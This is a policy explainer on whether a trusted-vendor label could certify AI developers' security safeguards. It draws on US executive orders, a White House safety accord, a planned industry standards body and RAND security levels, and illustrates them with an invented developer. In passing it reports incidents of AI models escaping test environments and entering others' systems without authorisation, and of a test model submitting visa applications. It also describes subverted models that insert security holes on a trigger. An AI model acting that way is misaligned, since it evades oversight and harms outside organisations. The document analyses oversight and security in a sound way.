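# Certifying AI developers' safeguards: can a trusted-vendor label work without audited standards?

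## What would a trusted-vendor label for AI developers certify?

A trusted-vendor label is a public mark or listing for companies that meet a set of security requirements. For an AI developer, meaning a company that trains large AI models, the requirements would cover its safeguards, which are the measures that keep outsiders from stealing its models, customers from misusing them, and the models themselves from taking harmful actions. Government departments, hospitals and banks would look for the label because they cannot measure these safeguards themselves, just as shoppers look for the ENERGY STAR mark because they cannot measure a refrigerator's energy use.

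Outsiders cannot see what there is to measure at an AI developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, so publishing more information will not solve the problem. Someone with access has to examine the details and report a conclusion that outsiders can use. Several terms for this kind of work sound interchangeable but have different meanings.

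### The vocabulary

A control is a specific technical or organisational measure that reduces a security risk. For example, requiring two people to approve any copying of an AI model is a control against theft. A safeguard is any control that an AI developer uses to prevent theft of its models, misuse of them, or harmful actions by them.

A standard is a written set of requirements that a recognised body has approved for repeated use. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) use a water pipe to illustrate two kinds of standard. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it, but the maker may choose any material. A design standard requires copper of a given gauge and diameter, so a stainless steel pipe fails however strong it is. In their other example, a standard that covers only a coffee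 pot's cord cannot support a claim that the pot is electrically safe, because it doesn't cover the heating element. For an AI developer, the scope of an assessment is the particular systems, models, sites and dates it covers.

An audited standard is one that an outside assessor checks against evidence by a stated method. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, defines an audit as gathering relevant information and judging objectively how far it meets the requirements. A note adds that the requirements must exist before the audit begins. An assessor who decides what to look for only after starting may do useful work, but that work is closer to consulting.

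Self-attestation is a developer's own statement that it meets the requirements, with no outside check. Carnahan and Phelps consider such declarations suitable where failure would do little damage, where the law punishes false claims, or where someone can pull bad products off the market. Model theft fits the last condition poorly, because nobody can recall a copied file. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, checks by a consultant who works for the developer and under its control still count as the developer's own.

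Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that requirements are met. For example, an inspector with no stake in a house's sale can certify its wiring, and ENERGY STAR relies on independent certifiers. The international definition excludes assessors who have an interest as users of what they assess. A government-run label could easily fall outside this definition, because a ministry that buys AI models and inspects the companies selling them is a "second party". The international vocabulary has no special term for the statement such a ministry would issue.

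Accreditation is a higher body's approval of an assessor after checking its competence and independence. The US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, recognises and audits private laboratories that test products for use at work. A worker who plugs in a drill relies on both the laboratory's testing and OSHA's audits. However, ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity does not in itself create a legal guarantee.

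### Three things the label might cover

A label might certify any of three things. The first is that the developer protects the files holding a model's weights, and the computers and accounts around them, against theft and tampering. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. The second is that the developer has safeguards against misuse by customers, such as filters that block help with a cyberattack or monitoring that detects patterns of abuse. The third is how the model itself behaves, including whether it pursues the wrong goal or damages a user's property during an innocent task. Brundage and colleagues divide their proposed audits in nearly the same way, but add a fourth category for social effects such as addiction to AI, which a security label would probably leave out.

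Protecting the files most resembles what security certifiers already do. They examine an organisation with servers, doors, passwords and employees. An assessor can ask which accounts can read the weights, compare the list with the staff register, sample the access log, and bring in a penetration tester, a specialist who tries to break in with permission. Certifiers already assess companies against ISO 27001, the common international standard for managing information security. But Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, found that security standards specific to AI were still underdeveloped. One goal they sketch for the highest-risk developers is to keep sophisticated state attackers from stealing or altering the weights. Most companies with an ordinary security certificate have never had to show that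 they can do this.

Protection against misuse is harder to certify. An assessor can confirm that a filter is running for every customer, but people keep inventing new ways to phrase requests, so a passed test becomes weaker evidence within months that the filter works.

Product certification methods are least suited to the model's own behaviour. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report from an international panel convened partly by the University of Toronto, explains why. Results are probabilistic, and systems change gradually through updates and new data until it is unclear which version a certificate described. Components from other suppliers arrive already trained and opaque, and some of the mathematics leads to decisions that people can neither understand nor predict. For the near term, the panel recommends examining the developer's process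 instead: how it assesses risk, how it deals with what it finds, and whether it keeps monitoring afterwards.

That is a reasonable stopgap, but it changes what the certificate means. A company can have excellent written procedures and still sell a bad product. The Certification Working Group warns that people often mistake a certificate for a company's management system for a certificate for its product, and a label with only the word "trusted" encourages that mistake.

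### What certification is easily confused with

Certifying a developer means examining how the company works, whereas capability testing measures what one model can do. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office, had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 provides for more such assessments, with developers voluntarily giving the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other selected organisations receive it. If testers find that a model is very good at breaking into computers, the developer has a stronger reason to guard it, but the testers still don't know whether the developer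 does so.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should look at the whole organisation, because risk arises from software, hardware and governance together. It can also arise from a model that the company uses only internally. They call it an abstraction error when an assessor studies one component and draws a conclusion about the whole company.

A pledge is a promise about future conduct, so an assessor has nothing to examine until the company acts on it. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described their commitments as part of a self-regulatory framework.

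Approving customers is also different from certifying vendors, though the terms are easily confused. Under EO 14409, a "trusted partner" is an organisation that may receive early access to an advanced model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's guidance for companies thinking of applying. A trusted vendor would be a company that supplies models. If a hospital hears that a software company is a trusted partner, it learns nothing about how that company guards any models of its own.

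Licensing amounts to certification that a developer cannot decline. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, treats mandatory certification before release as licensing and records the objection that it would favour established companies over newcomers. EO 14409 avoids licensing and, in a passage quoted by CPO Magazine, states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

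### Five parts, and one invented developer

Mitch and colleagues compared seven US security regimes, in fields from nuclear power to payment cards, and found four elements in all of them: an organisation able to run the scheme, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more frequent. Too little data is public for them to establish which regime produced the best security. For a label, it helps to divide verification in two, because the firm that assesses a developer must also be checked. It also helps to list the public statement separately, because a label is for outsiders. A scheme then needs a written requirement, an assessor, someone who checks the assessor, a public statement, and a consequence for failing.

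Take an invented developer, Pellworth, with 300 employees, one large model and space in a rented data centre. A hospital group has told Pellworth that it will buy only from labelled vendors, so Pellworth applies. (Its path borrows from the hypothetical schemes that Mitch and colleagues outline.)

To apply, Pellworth registers its model, lists the systems it wants covered, and assesses itself against each written requirement. One requires two named employees to approve every copy of the weights, and the company to keep a record of each approval for a year. Pellworth's head of security believes the company does this and ticks the box. If the scheme had asked only for "appropriate protection" of the weights, Pellworth and a company that keeps its weights on a shared drive would both have ticked the box, and no assessor could have proved either of them wrong.

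General guidance does not replace missing standards. The Certification Working Group complains that people already misuse documents such as NIST's risk management framework as a basis for assessment, although most such documents were never meant for it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signatories of the White House accord are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 but have set January dates for control standards. The auditors may therefore be hired before the standards they are supposed to audit against are ready.

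Pellworth's assessor comes for two weeks. She picks forty copies of the weights from the storage log and checks whether each has two approvals. Thirty-seven do. The other three don't, because an automatic backup account made them and nobody at Pellworth had thought of a backup as a copy. Whoever completed the self-assessment had answered honestly but had not opened that log, and without an assessor Pellworth would have received its label with the gap still there. Real cases look similar. Mitch and colleagues report that US health officials found widespread non-compliance once they began auditing organisations that had previously assessed themselves, and a 2019 audit of defence contractors that had vouched for their own security found some without multifactor authentication.

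Pellworth chose this assessor and pays her firm. A rival had offered a lower price and a three-day visit, in which its staff would have read the copying policy but never asked for the log. An accreditation body is meant to prevent audits like the rival's. It sits in on some audits, reopens a sample of files, and can withdraw its approval from a firm that does poor work. Without such a body, both firms could issue the same certificate, and a buyer could not tell them apart. In the payment card industry, outside researchers found that some of the scanning tools behind the certificates missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes passed.

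Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would be modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies and could revoke accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who would oversee the auditors under the White House accord. Desai has a commercial stake in the answer as head of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments.

Pellworth gets 30 days to bring the backup account under the two-person rule, the deadline Mitch and colleagues suggest for critical failures (they allow 90 for moderate ones). Once the assessor confirms the repair, the scheme adds Pellworth to a public register. The entry gives the version of the requirements, the assessor's name, the date of the assessment, an expiry date two years later, and the scope. The scope covers weight storage and the training computers at one data centre, along with the staff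 accounts that can reach them, but not misuse filters or the model's behaviour. The hospital group's purchasing officer therefore knows to ask separately how the model handles questions from patients. A badge on Pellworth's website would not have shown her that the assessment left this out.

The register does not need to include everything. In *Market Development* (2024), NTIA agrees with a group of 23 attorneys general that transparency about the evaluation process is critical, but publishing a description of the backup gap before it was repaired would have helped a thief more than anyone else. Brundage and colleagues would send the full audit report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publish a summary or a redacted version.

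Nine months later, Pellworth moves its weights to a second data centre. It has to report the move because the certificate covers only the old site. (Brundage and colleagues think that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want them to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold.) The assessor visits and finds that engineers switched off the two-person approval rule to meet a launch date. Pellworth agrees to a corrective plan and misses the deadline. The scheme suspends the certificate (a temporary restriction, in the ISO/IEC vocabulary) and marks the suspension in the register. The next step would be withdrawal. The hospital group holds back its next order. Three weeks later the approval rule is working again.

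If the scheme had no power to suspend the label, Pellworth could have ignored the assessor's finding. US electricity companies worked for years under voluntary reliability rules, which some did not fully follow, until Congress gave the industry's oversight body the power to impose penalties in 2005. A voluntary label scheme has less power than that. It can only take away the label, and Pellworth minds losing it only because the hospital group cares whether it has one. Mitch and colleagues observe the same limit in defence work, where a company that does not depend on classified contracts can give them up if the security rules become too burdensome.

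After two years the certificate expires and Pellworth applies again. It now has a larger model and twice the staff, and it lets the model do routine maintenance on the servers that store the weights. The assessor can reuse very little of the old file. She starts with the list of systems Pellworth wants covered and asks what the company has left off.

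## What have governments and companies proposed or agreed so far?

The scheme Pellworth joined had a written requirement, an assessor, someone who checked the assessor, a public statement, and a consequence for failing. None of the US arrangements for AI developers described below has all five. EO 14409, the White House accord and a standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all voluntary. They mostly concern what models can do or how they behave, not how well a developer protects them.

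### Executive Order 14409

The order followed a jump in AI models' ability to find security flaws in software. In April 2026, a preview of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware links the order to Mythos and similar models, and reports that an early draft would have made government vetting mandatory. The version President Trump signed in June makes vetting voluntary. The review period also fell from 90 days to 30 before the signing, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

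Under Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies build a classified set of tests of how capable a model is at advanced cyber operations, and they set a threshold. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development crosses that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it is called a "covered frontier model" (frontier models are the most capable ones of their time). The government's 30 days of access then come before the model goes to trusted partners. The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

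Early access of this kind already existed. Fortune (2026) reported that, on the day of the order, Anthropic added 150 organisations to the group of technology companies, banks and others that could use Mythos. The government now has a say in who gets such access, which Tom's Hardware expected to draw heavy criticism.

Suppose Pellworth trains a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. It asks the government to test the model, and the NSA designates it. Officials study it for 30 days, then agree with Pellworth that a power company and two banks should have it first. By then officials know a lot about what a thief could do with the model, but they have not had to ask whether Pellworth's backup account copies the weights without approval. The cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements in Section 3 apply to the government's access to the model, not to how the developer stores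 it day to day.

A presidential memorandum issued three days later is more relevant to theft. It directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technologies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, suggests this could mean shared information, joint testing and technical support. This work may well make developers safer, but it doesn't give any of them a pass or fail.

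The order's statement that it creates no mandatory licence governs only how Section 3 may be read. Congress could still create one, and the administration has used compulsion by other means. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The briefing also says the voluntary process could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the problem. The order provides no new money and relies on funds Congress has already appropriated.

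The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to finish the benchmark and the framework for developers. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 7 August that many details of the new process remained confidential. In June, the order had publicly set out which agencies build the tests, who makes the designation, and how long the government may have the model. The tests are deliberately secret. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for telling buyers anything.

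### Who sets the cyber threshold, and who counts as a trusted partner?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch an error. The objection largely holds, even though several departments develop the benchmark together and the director has to consult others, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. All of them work for the same government on the same classified material. The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors and leaving the final decision with the agencies.

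Even with outside assessors, the benchmark would not test vendors, so a developer with excellent security would get the same score for the same model as a developer with none.

The Federation also complains that nobody has published criteria for trusted partners. This matters commercially as well as for security, because a bank with early access to a strong model can find and fix its weaknesses before attackers have a comparable model. Without criteria, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether it fell short on security, on its importance to critical infrastructure, or on its standing with officials. The Federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on function. These would be the order's first written requirements that outsiders could read, though they would apply to the organisations that receive models and not to developers.

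### The White House accord

The "Super Intelligence" safety accord concerns AI developers. Trump published the two-page text, which includes a page of signatures, on his social network on 29 September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it, though the White House's later statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that a company training and deploying frontier models should have.

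- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developer intends, during both training and deployment. The monitoring covers risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not break into technical systems.
- **An internal checking team.** Its members verify that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that someone repairs the problems they find.
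- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This person or firm is independent of the company and assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and see to it that repairs happen.

At Pellworth, the rule that two people approve each copy of the weights would be an internal control. The checking team would have looked at the storage log and might have noticed the three unapproved backups before any outsider arrived. If the team had missed them, the external auditor might still have found them. The board committee would have heard about the gap and asked a month later whether the backup account now followed the rule. This structure is sensible, and each layer gives the one before it a reason to be careful.

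Pellworth's rule, though, guards against theft of the weights, which Mascellino's account of the four layers does not mention. The accord followed a run of incidents of a different kind. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. The accord's controls target the model's own behaviour and, to some extent, its dangerous capabilities. A company could satisfy all four layers, as Mascellino describes them, and still keep its weights where a determined intruder could copy them.

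The accord also contains no requirements that an assessor could test. "Monitor capabilities and alignment" does not specify which capabilities to monitor, how often, or what result should stop a launch. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they evidently know that this work still has to be done.

In December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

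### What can an auditor check before the standards exist?

An auditor who starts work on 31 December may strictly have nothing to audit until the minimum standards are due a month later. She can still confirm that the internal team exists and has access to the logs it needs. If the company already has written safety and security policies, she can check whether it follows them. She can also read the roadmap and tell the company which planned rules are too vague to test, which may be her most valuable work that winter. However, if she suggests the wording of a rule in January, she will be judging her own advice in June.

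From 31 January, an auditor should have a standard to work with, but probably not one that all companies share. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's phrase "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which suggests that each company writes its own. One company might require that a model stay cut off from the internet during every hacking test, while another might require only that an engineer approve the connection. Both companies' auditors could truthfully report full compliance, and a buyer couldn't tell from the reports which company was more careful.

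Auditors also need records to test whether a control works, and those take time to build up. Pellworth's assessor found the backup problem because she could pick forty copies out of a log. On 1 February an auditor can see that a new rule exists and that someone has configured the software to enforce it, but not whether staff follow it when a launch is late. Any report from the first weeks of 2027 will therefore mostly cover how the company designed its controls, and evidence that they work will take months longer. A board committee that meets in mid-January will likewise be reviewing plans.

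It is also somewhat unclear what the companies are hiring auditors to do. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are working, but in the December statement the companies agreed to hire an auditor to "monitor model safety". An auditor could do that by testing models without ever checking access logs.

Hiring an auditor before the standard is finished makes some sense, because finding a firm and agreeing terms takes weeks. A company that waited until February to start looking would get its first real findings even later. The danger is that on 1 January six companies may be able to announce, accurately, that they have external safety auditors before any auditor has had a finished standard to compare them with.

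### The Super Intelligence Force

The companies agreed these dates with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' internal standards are due.

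At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a report from the president's council of science and technology advisers. The report is meant to evaluate risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last area could easily cover what a developer's controls should look like, but a risk evaluation would not itself set requirements. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

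The Force's members have divided up the work. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions). The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification, inadequate corrective action or a failure to take responsibility.

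Prompt reporting would be useful, but a company can report only the incidents it has noticed, and Pellworth had not noticed its backup account. The warning also specified no penalty. A public rebuke from the director of national intelligence is surely unpleasant, but developers have nowhere to look up in advance what would prompt one, and buyers cannot tell whether silence means good conduct or an unreported problem.

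The government has a specialist testing centre in the Commerce Department, which could in principle supply evidence for a label. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), however, officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and the request raised concerns about the centre's independence. If the White House negotiates commitments with companies and also hears first from the people who test their models, outsiders have reason to wonder how freely the centre could report unfavourable results.

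### A standards body on the FINRA model

The companies' own plan goes further than the accord on some of these points. It grew out of a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in July 2026. He wanted a US-led body to vet frontier models before release and to slow the industry if needed, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). The proposed body was modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. In his essay, Hassabis asked for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous", as quoted in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards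 body* (2026).

Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A fuller Chinese-language summary of The Information's report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), attributes the failure to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

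According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also specify how developers are to carry out their existing voluntary promises, and set up a system for qualifying audit firms and individual auditors.

The work on promises and on auditors would fill two gaps in the accord. A promise to protect the model weights could become a rule that an assessor can test, such as requiring two named employees to approve each copy. An audit firm that offered a three-day visit and never asked for the log might lose its qualification. This is the only US arrangement under way that has a planned check on the assessor.

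Whether the Authority would be a good check depends on who controls it. The companies it assesses would be its founders, and it would decide what counts as a pass and who may judge that. FINRA has the same conflict of interest in principle, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, and US law requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to such a body. A brokerage that dislikes a FINRA ruling therefore cannot leave and keep selling shares. Nobody has yet set out what the Authority could do to a developer that ignored its rules, and without federal backing a developer could presumably resign.

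Its scope is unsettled too. The Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. The first round of assessments is not expected to cover Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, but they could be included later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the standards will act as a barrier to competitors, especially open-model developers. That fear is reasonable for any requirement to protect weights from theft, because a developer that publishes its weights could never meet it.

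The working group has also not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members think the Commerce Department's centre lacks the resources for increasingly complex testing and want to supplement it, but how the two would divide the work is undecided. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry body founded by the same three companies and Microsoft, was sceptical of the project. This person told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation.

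### The case for voluntary measures

The administration argues mainly from speed and competition. EO 14409 opens by crediting American AI leadership to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to stifle it with burdensome regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to improve cybersecurity while keeping the country ahead. On this view, a licence would delay the models that defenders need while foreign competitors continued to advance.

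After the accord was signed, Trump also argued to reporters that frontier models are very complex and hard for someone from outside to "get into". He praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers and called the accord "morally binding". He said that if people used models for harm, the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with them. Duball, who reports these remarks, also quotes the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, as saying that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI. Johnson's remark lends some support to the view that a detailed statute would become outdated.

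The six companies moved quickly under the voluntary accord, going from signatures to dated commitments in about nine weeks. It's hard to imagine Congress passing a law on the subject that fast. The accord also says its measures may eventually have to be written into law, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start. A voluntary period could lead to a better standard later, because companies could try out controls and auditors could learn which of them can be tested.

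The argument from complexity is weaker. If outsiders struggle to understand a model, buyers have more need of a specialist to examine the company for them, and the accord itself calls for one. Prosecution is not enough either. EO 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That may deter some of them, but an arrest comes after the weights have been stolen or the hospital's systems have failed. Above all, an unenforced promise binds mainly the companies that would have kept it anyway, and companies can decline to join, as some did.

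In the week before the accord, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, and Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies sort models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and set required safeguards for each level. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face consequences. A label based on these levels could show which hazard level a developer's safeguards were fit for, giving buyers much more information than the word "trusted" does.

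### A mark that buyers could look for

Neither EO 14409 nor the accord gives AI developers a public trusted-vendor mark, and the reported functions of the Standards Authority do not include one. The Authority could easily add one if it gets standards and qualified auditors in place, because keeping a register like Pellworth's takes little work once someone has done the checking. The accord's signatories would have to wait until their auditors had issued a report.

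Some security firms have made a public commitment about their own use of AI. On 9 July 2026 CREST, an industry body for cybersecurity firms, launched an AI Charter with 73 founding signatories, about a tenth of its members. *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms* (Poireault, 2026) describes nine principles for firms that use AI in services such as penetration testing. Signatories promise to tell clients when they use AI, keep records that others can review, protect client data, and have qualified staff who can step in and overrule the system. A hospital that hires one of these firms to test its network can learn how the firm has promised to behave, but the charter gives it no information about the developer whose model the firm uses.

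One principle does affect developers indirectly, because it requires signatories to identify and manage the risks of AI they get from other companies. A conscientious security firm would therefore want to ask its model supplier how it protects the model's weights. If enough firms asked, developers would have a commercial reason to prepare an answer, and a trustworthy certificate would save them from answering the same questionnaire hundreds of times.

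For now the charter is a set of promises. CREST calls its approach self-regulation and hopes it will make government rules less necessary. But its chief executive, Nick Benson, told Poireault that the industry must move quickly from principles to thorough standards that can be independently assessed.

### The schemes against the five parts

The entries below describe each scheme as it stood in early December 2026.

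| Scheme | Written requirement | Assessor | Check on the assessor | Public statement | Consequence for failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark, which measures the model and not the developer's safeguards | NSA, with other agencies | None outside government | None required | None; participation is voluntary |
| White House accord | Four layers in outline; minimum internal standards due 31 January 2027 | External auditor, due 31 December 2026 | None named | Roadmap for controls due 31 December 2026; no register or label | None announced |
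| Super Intelligence Force | Demand for prompt incident reports and repairs | None; developers report on themselves | None | None announced | Warning with no stated penalty |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Standards for testing and incident reporting, not yet written | Outside auditors; its own testing role undecided | The Authority would qualify auditors | No label among its reported functions | Not set out |
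| CREST AI Charter (security firms only) | Nine principles | None yet | None yet | Public commitment by 73 firms | None reported |

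## Which safeguards are written down clearly enough to be audited?

The companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 January 2027 to produce minimum internal standards. They could borrow from several existing rulebooks, which differ widely in how much they leave to an assessor's judgement. One way to tell whether an outside firm can audit a requirement is to ask whether two competent assessors, examining the same evidence separately, would reach the same answer. "Two people approve every copy of the weights" passes this test, but "protect the weights appropriately" does not.

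### Rules for guarding the weights

Much of the later work on theft builds on five security levels that RAND (2024) drew up after interviewing 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) covers attacks by amateurs, and SL2 covers moderate efforts by professional hackers. SL3 adds crime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2. SL4 covers most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies, and SL5 covers most top-priority operations by the strongest states. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

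An assessor can't check directly whether a company would stop an intelligence agency, but she can check many of the measures RAND lists. At SL2 the weights are stored only on servers and never on staff laptops. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. Other entries are less specific, such as software updates, which RAND's summaries describe as "moderately frequent" at SL1, "frequent" at SL2 and "very frequent" at SL3. An appendix describes the measures more fully, but RAND doesn't present the levels as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

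The experts also disagreed about what would work against the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. An assessor could therefore report that Pellworth has every SL3 measure with more confidence than she could report that it would defeat a crime syndicate.

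In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from AI companies, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers the measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. Many of these are easy to judge as pass or fail. For example, every entrance to the protected area must have interlocking doors, two authorised people must be present at all times, and nobody may use a wireless device inside.

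The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. An assessor can measure that limit. If the weights take up two terabytes and the link carries one megabyte per second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy them, which gives the company time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

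Other parts of the draft are less settled. It requires companies to screen outside data for malicious content, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that reliable detection is still an open research problem. The draft does not yet include measures specific to a misaligned AI model. The company's own chief security officer or site manager accredits a protected facility, so a pass would be self-attestation unless someone from outside repeated the inspection.

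Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system and fills in its blanks. The catalogue's control on two-person approval begins "Enforce dual authorization for" and then leaves a blank for each organisation to list the actions it chooses. One company could list all copying of the weights and another only the deletion of backups, and both would comply. The SL5 draft narrows the choice by emphasising operations on the most sensitive models and requiring one of the two approvers for weight operations to be a specially vetted employee, but each company still decides the full list.

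NIST is working on its own overlays. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five, including one for AI developers. (The title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) As of 20 October, the project had produced a concept paper and an outline of one overlay, for predictive AI such as software that scores loan applications. In the outline, NIST (2026) was still asking for comments on the basic structure. *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the developers' overlay as a mapping from the catalogue to NIST's existing guidance on secure development and misuse. Such a mapping would save companies work, but it would produce an auditable standard only if someone also filled in the blanks.

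A thief may not need the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the know-how behind a model and identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain it. An employee can give away a valuable technique in a short conversation that leaves no entry in any log. An assessor could check who had access to the relevant documents and meetings, but could not reliably establish that a secret had stayed inside the company. RAND calls the framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

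### Rules against tampering

An intruder who gains access to a model's weights can also alter them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted coding model might insert security holes whenever it recognised a government contractor's naming style.

Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary standards in three levels that match SL3, SL4 and SL5. At the first level, a developer should withstand about ten experienced attackers with up to $1 million. At the second, it should withstand roughly 100 attackers working for a year with up to $10 million, and at the third, 1,000 attackers working for several years with close to $1 billion. NIST would write the levels in that order because some defences for the upper two still need research.

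They prefer clear standards to mandatory audits, so that companies can choose protections suited to their risks and government buyers have a benchmark. The budgets help a buyer understand what a level is for, but they don't help an assessor much, since she cannot spend $1 billion attacking a client and has to test individual measures instead.

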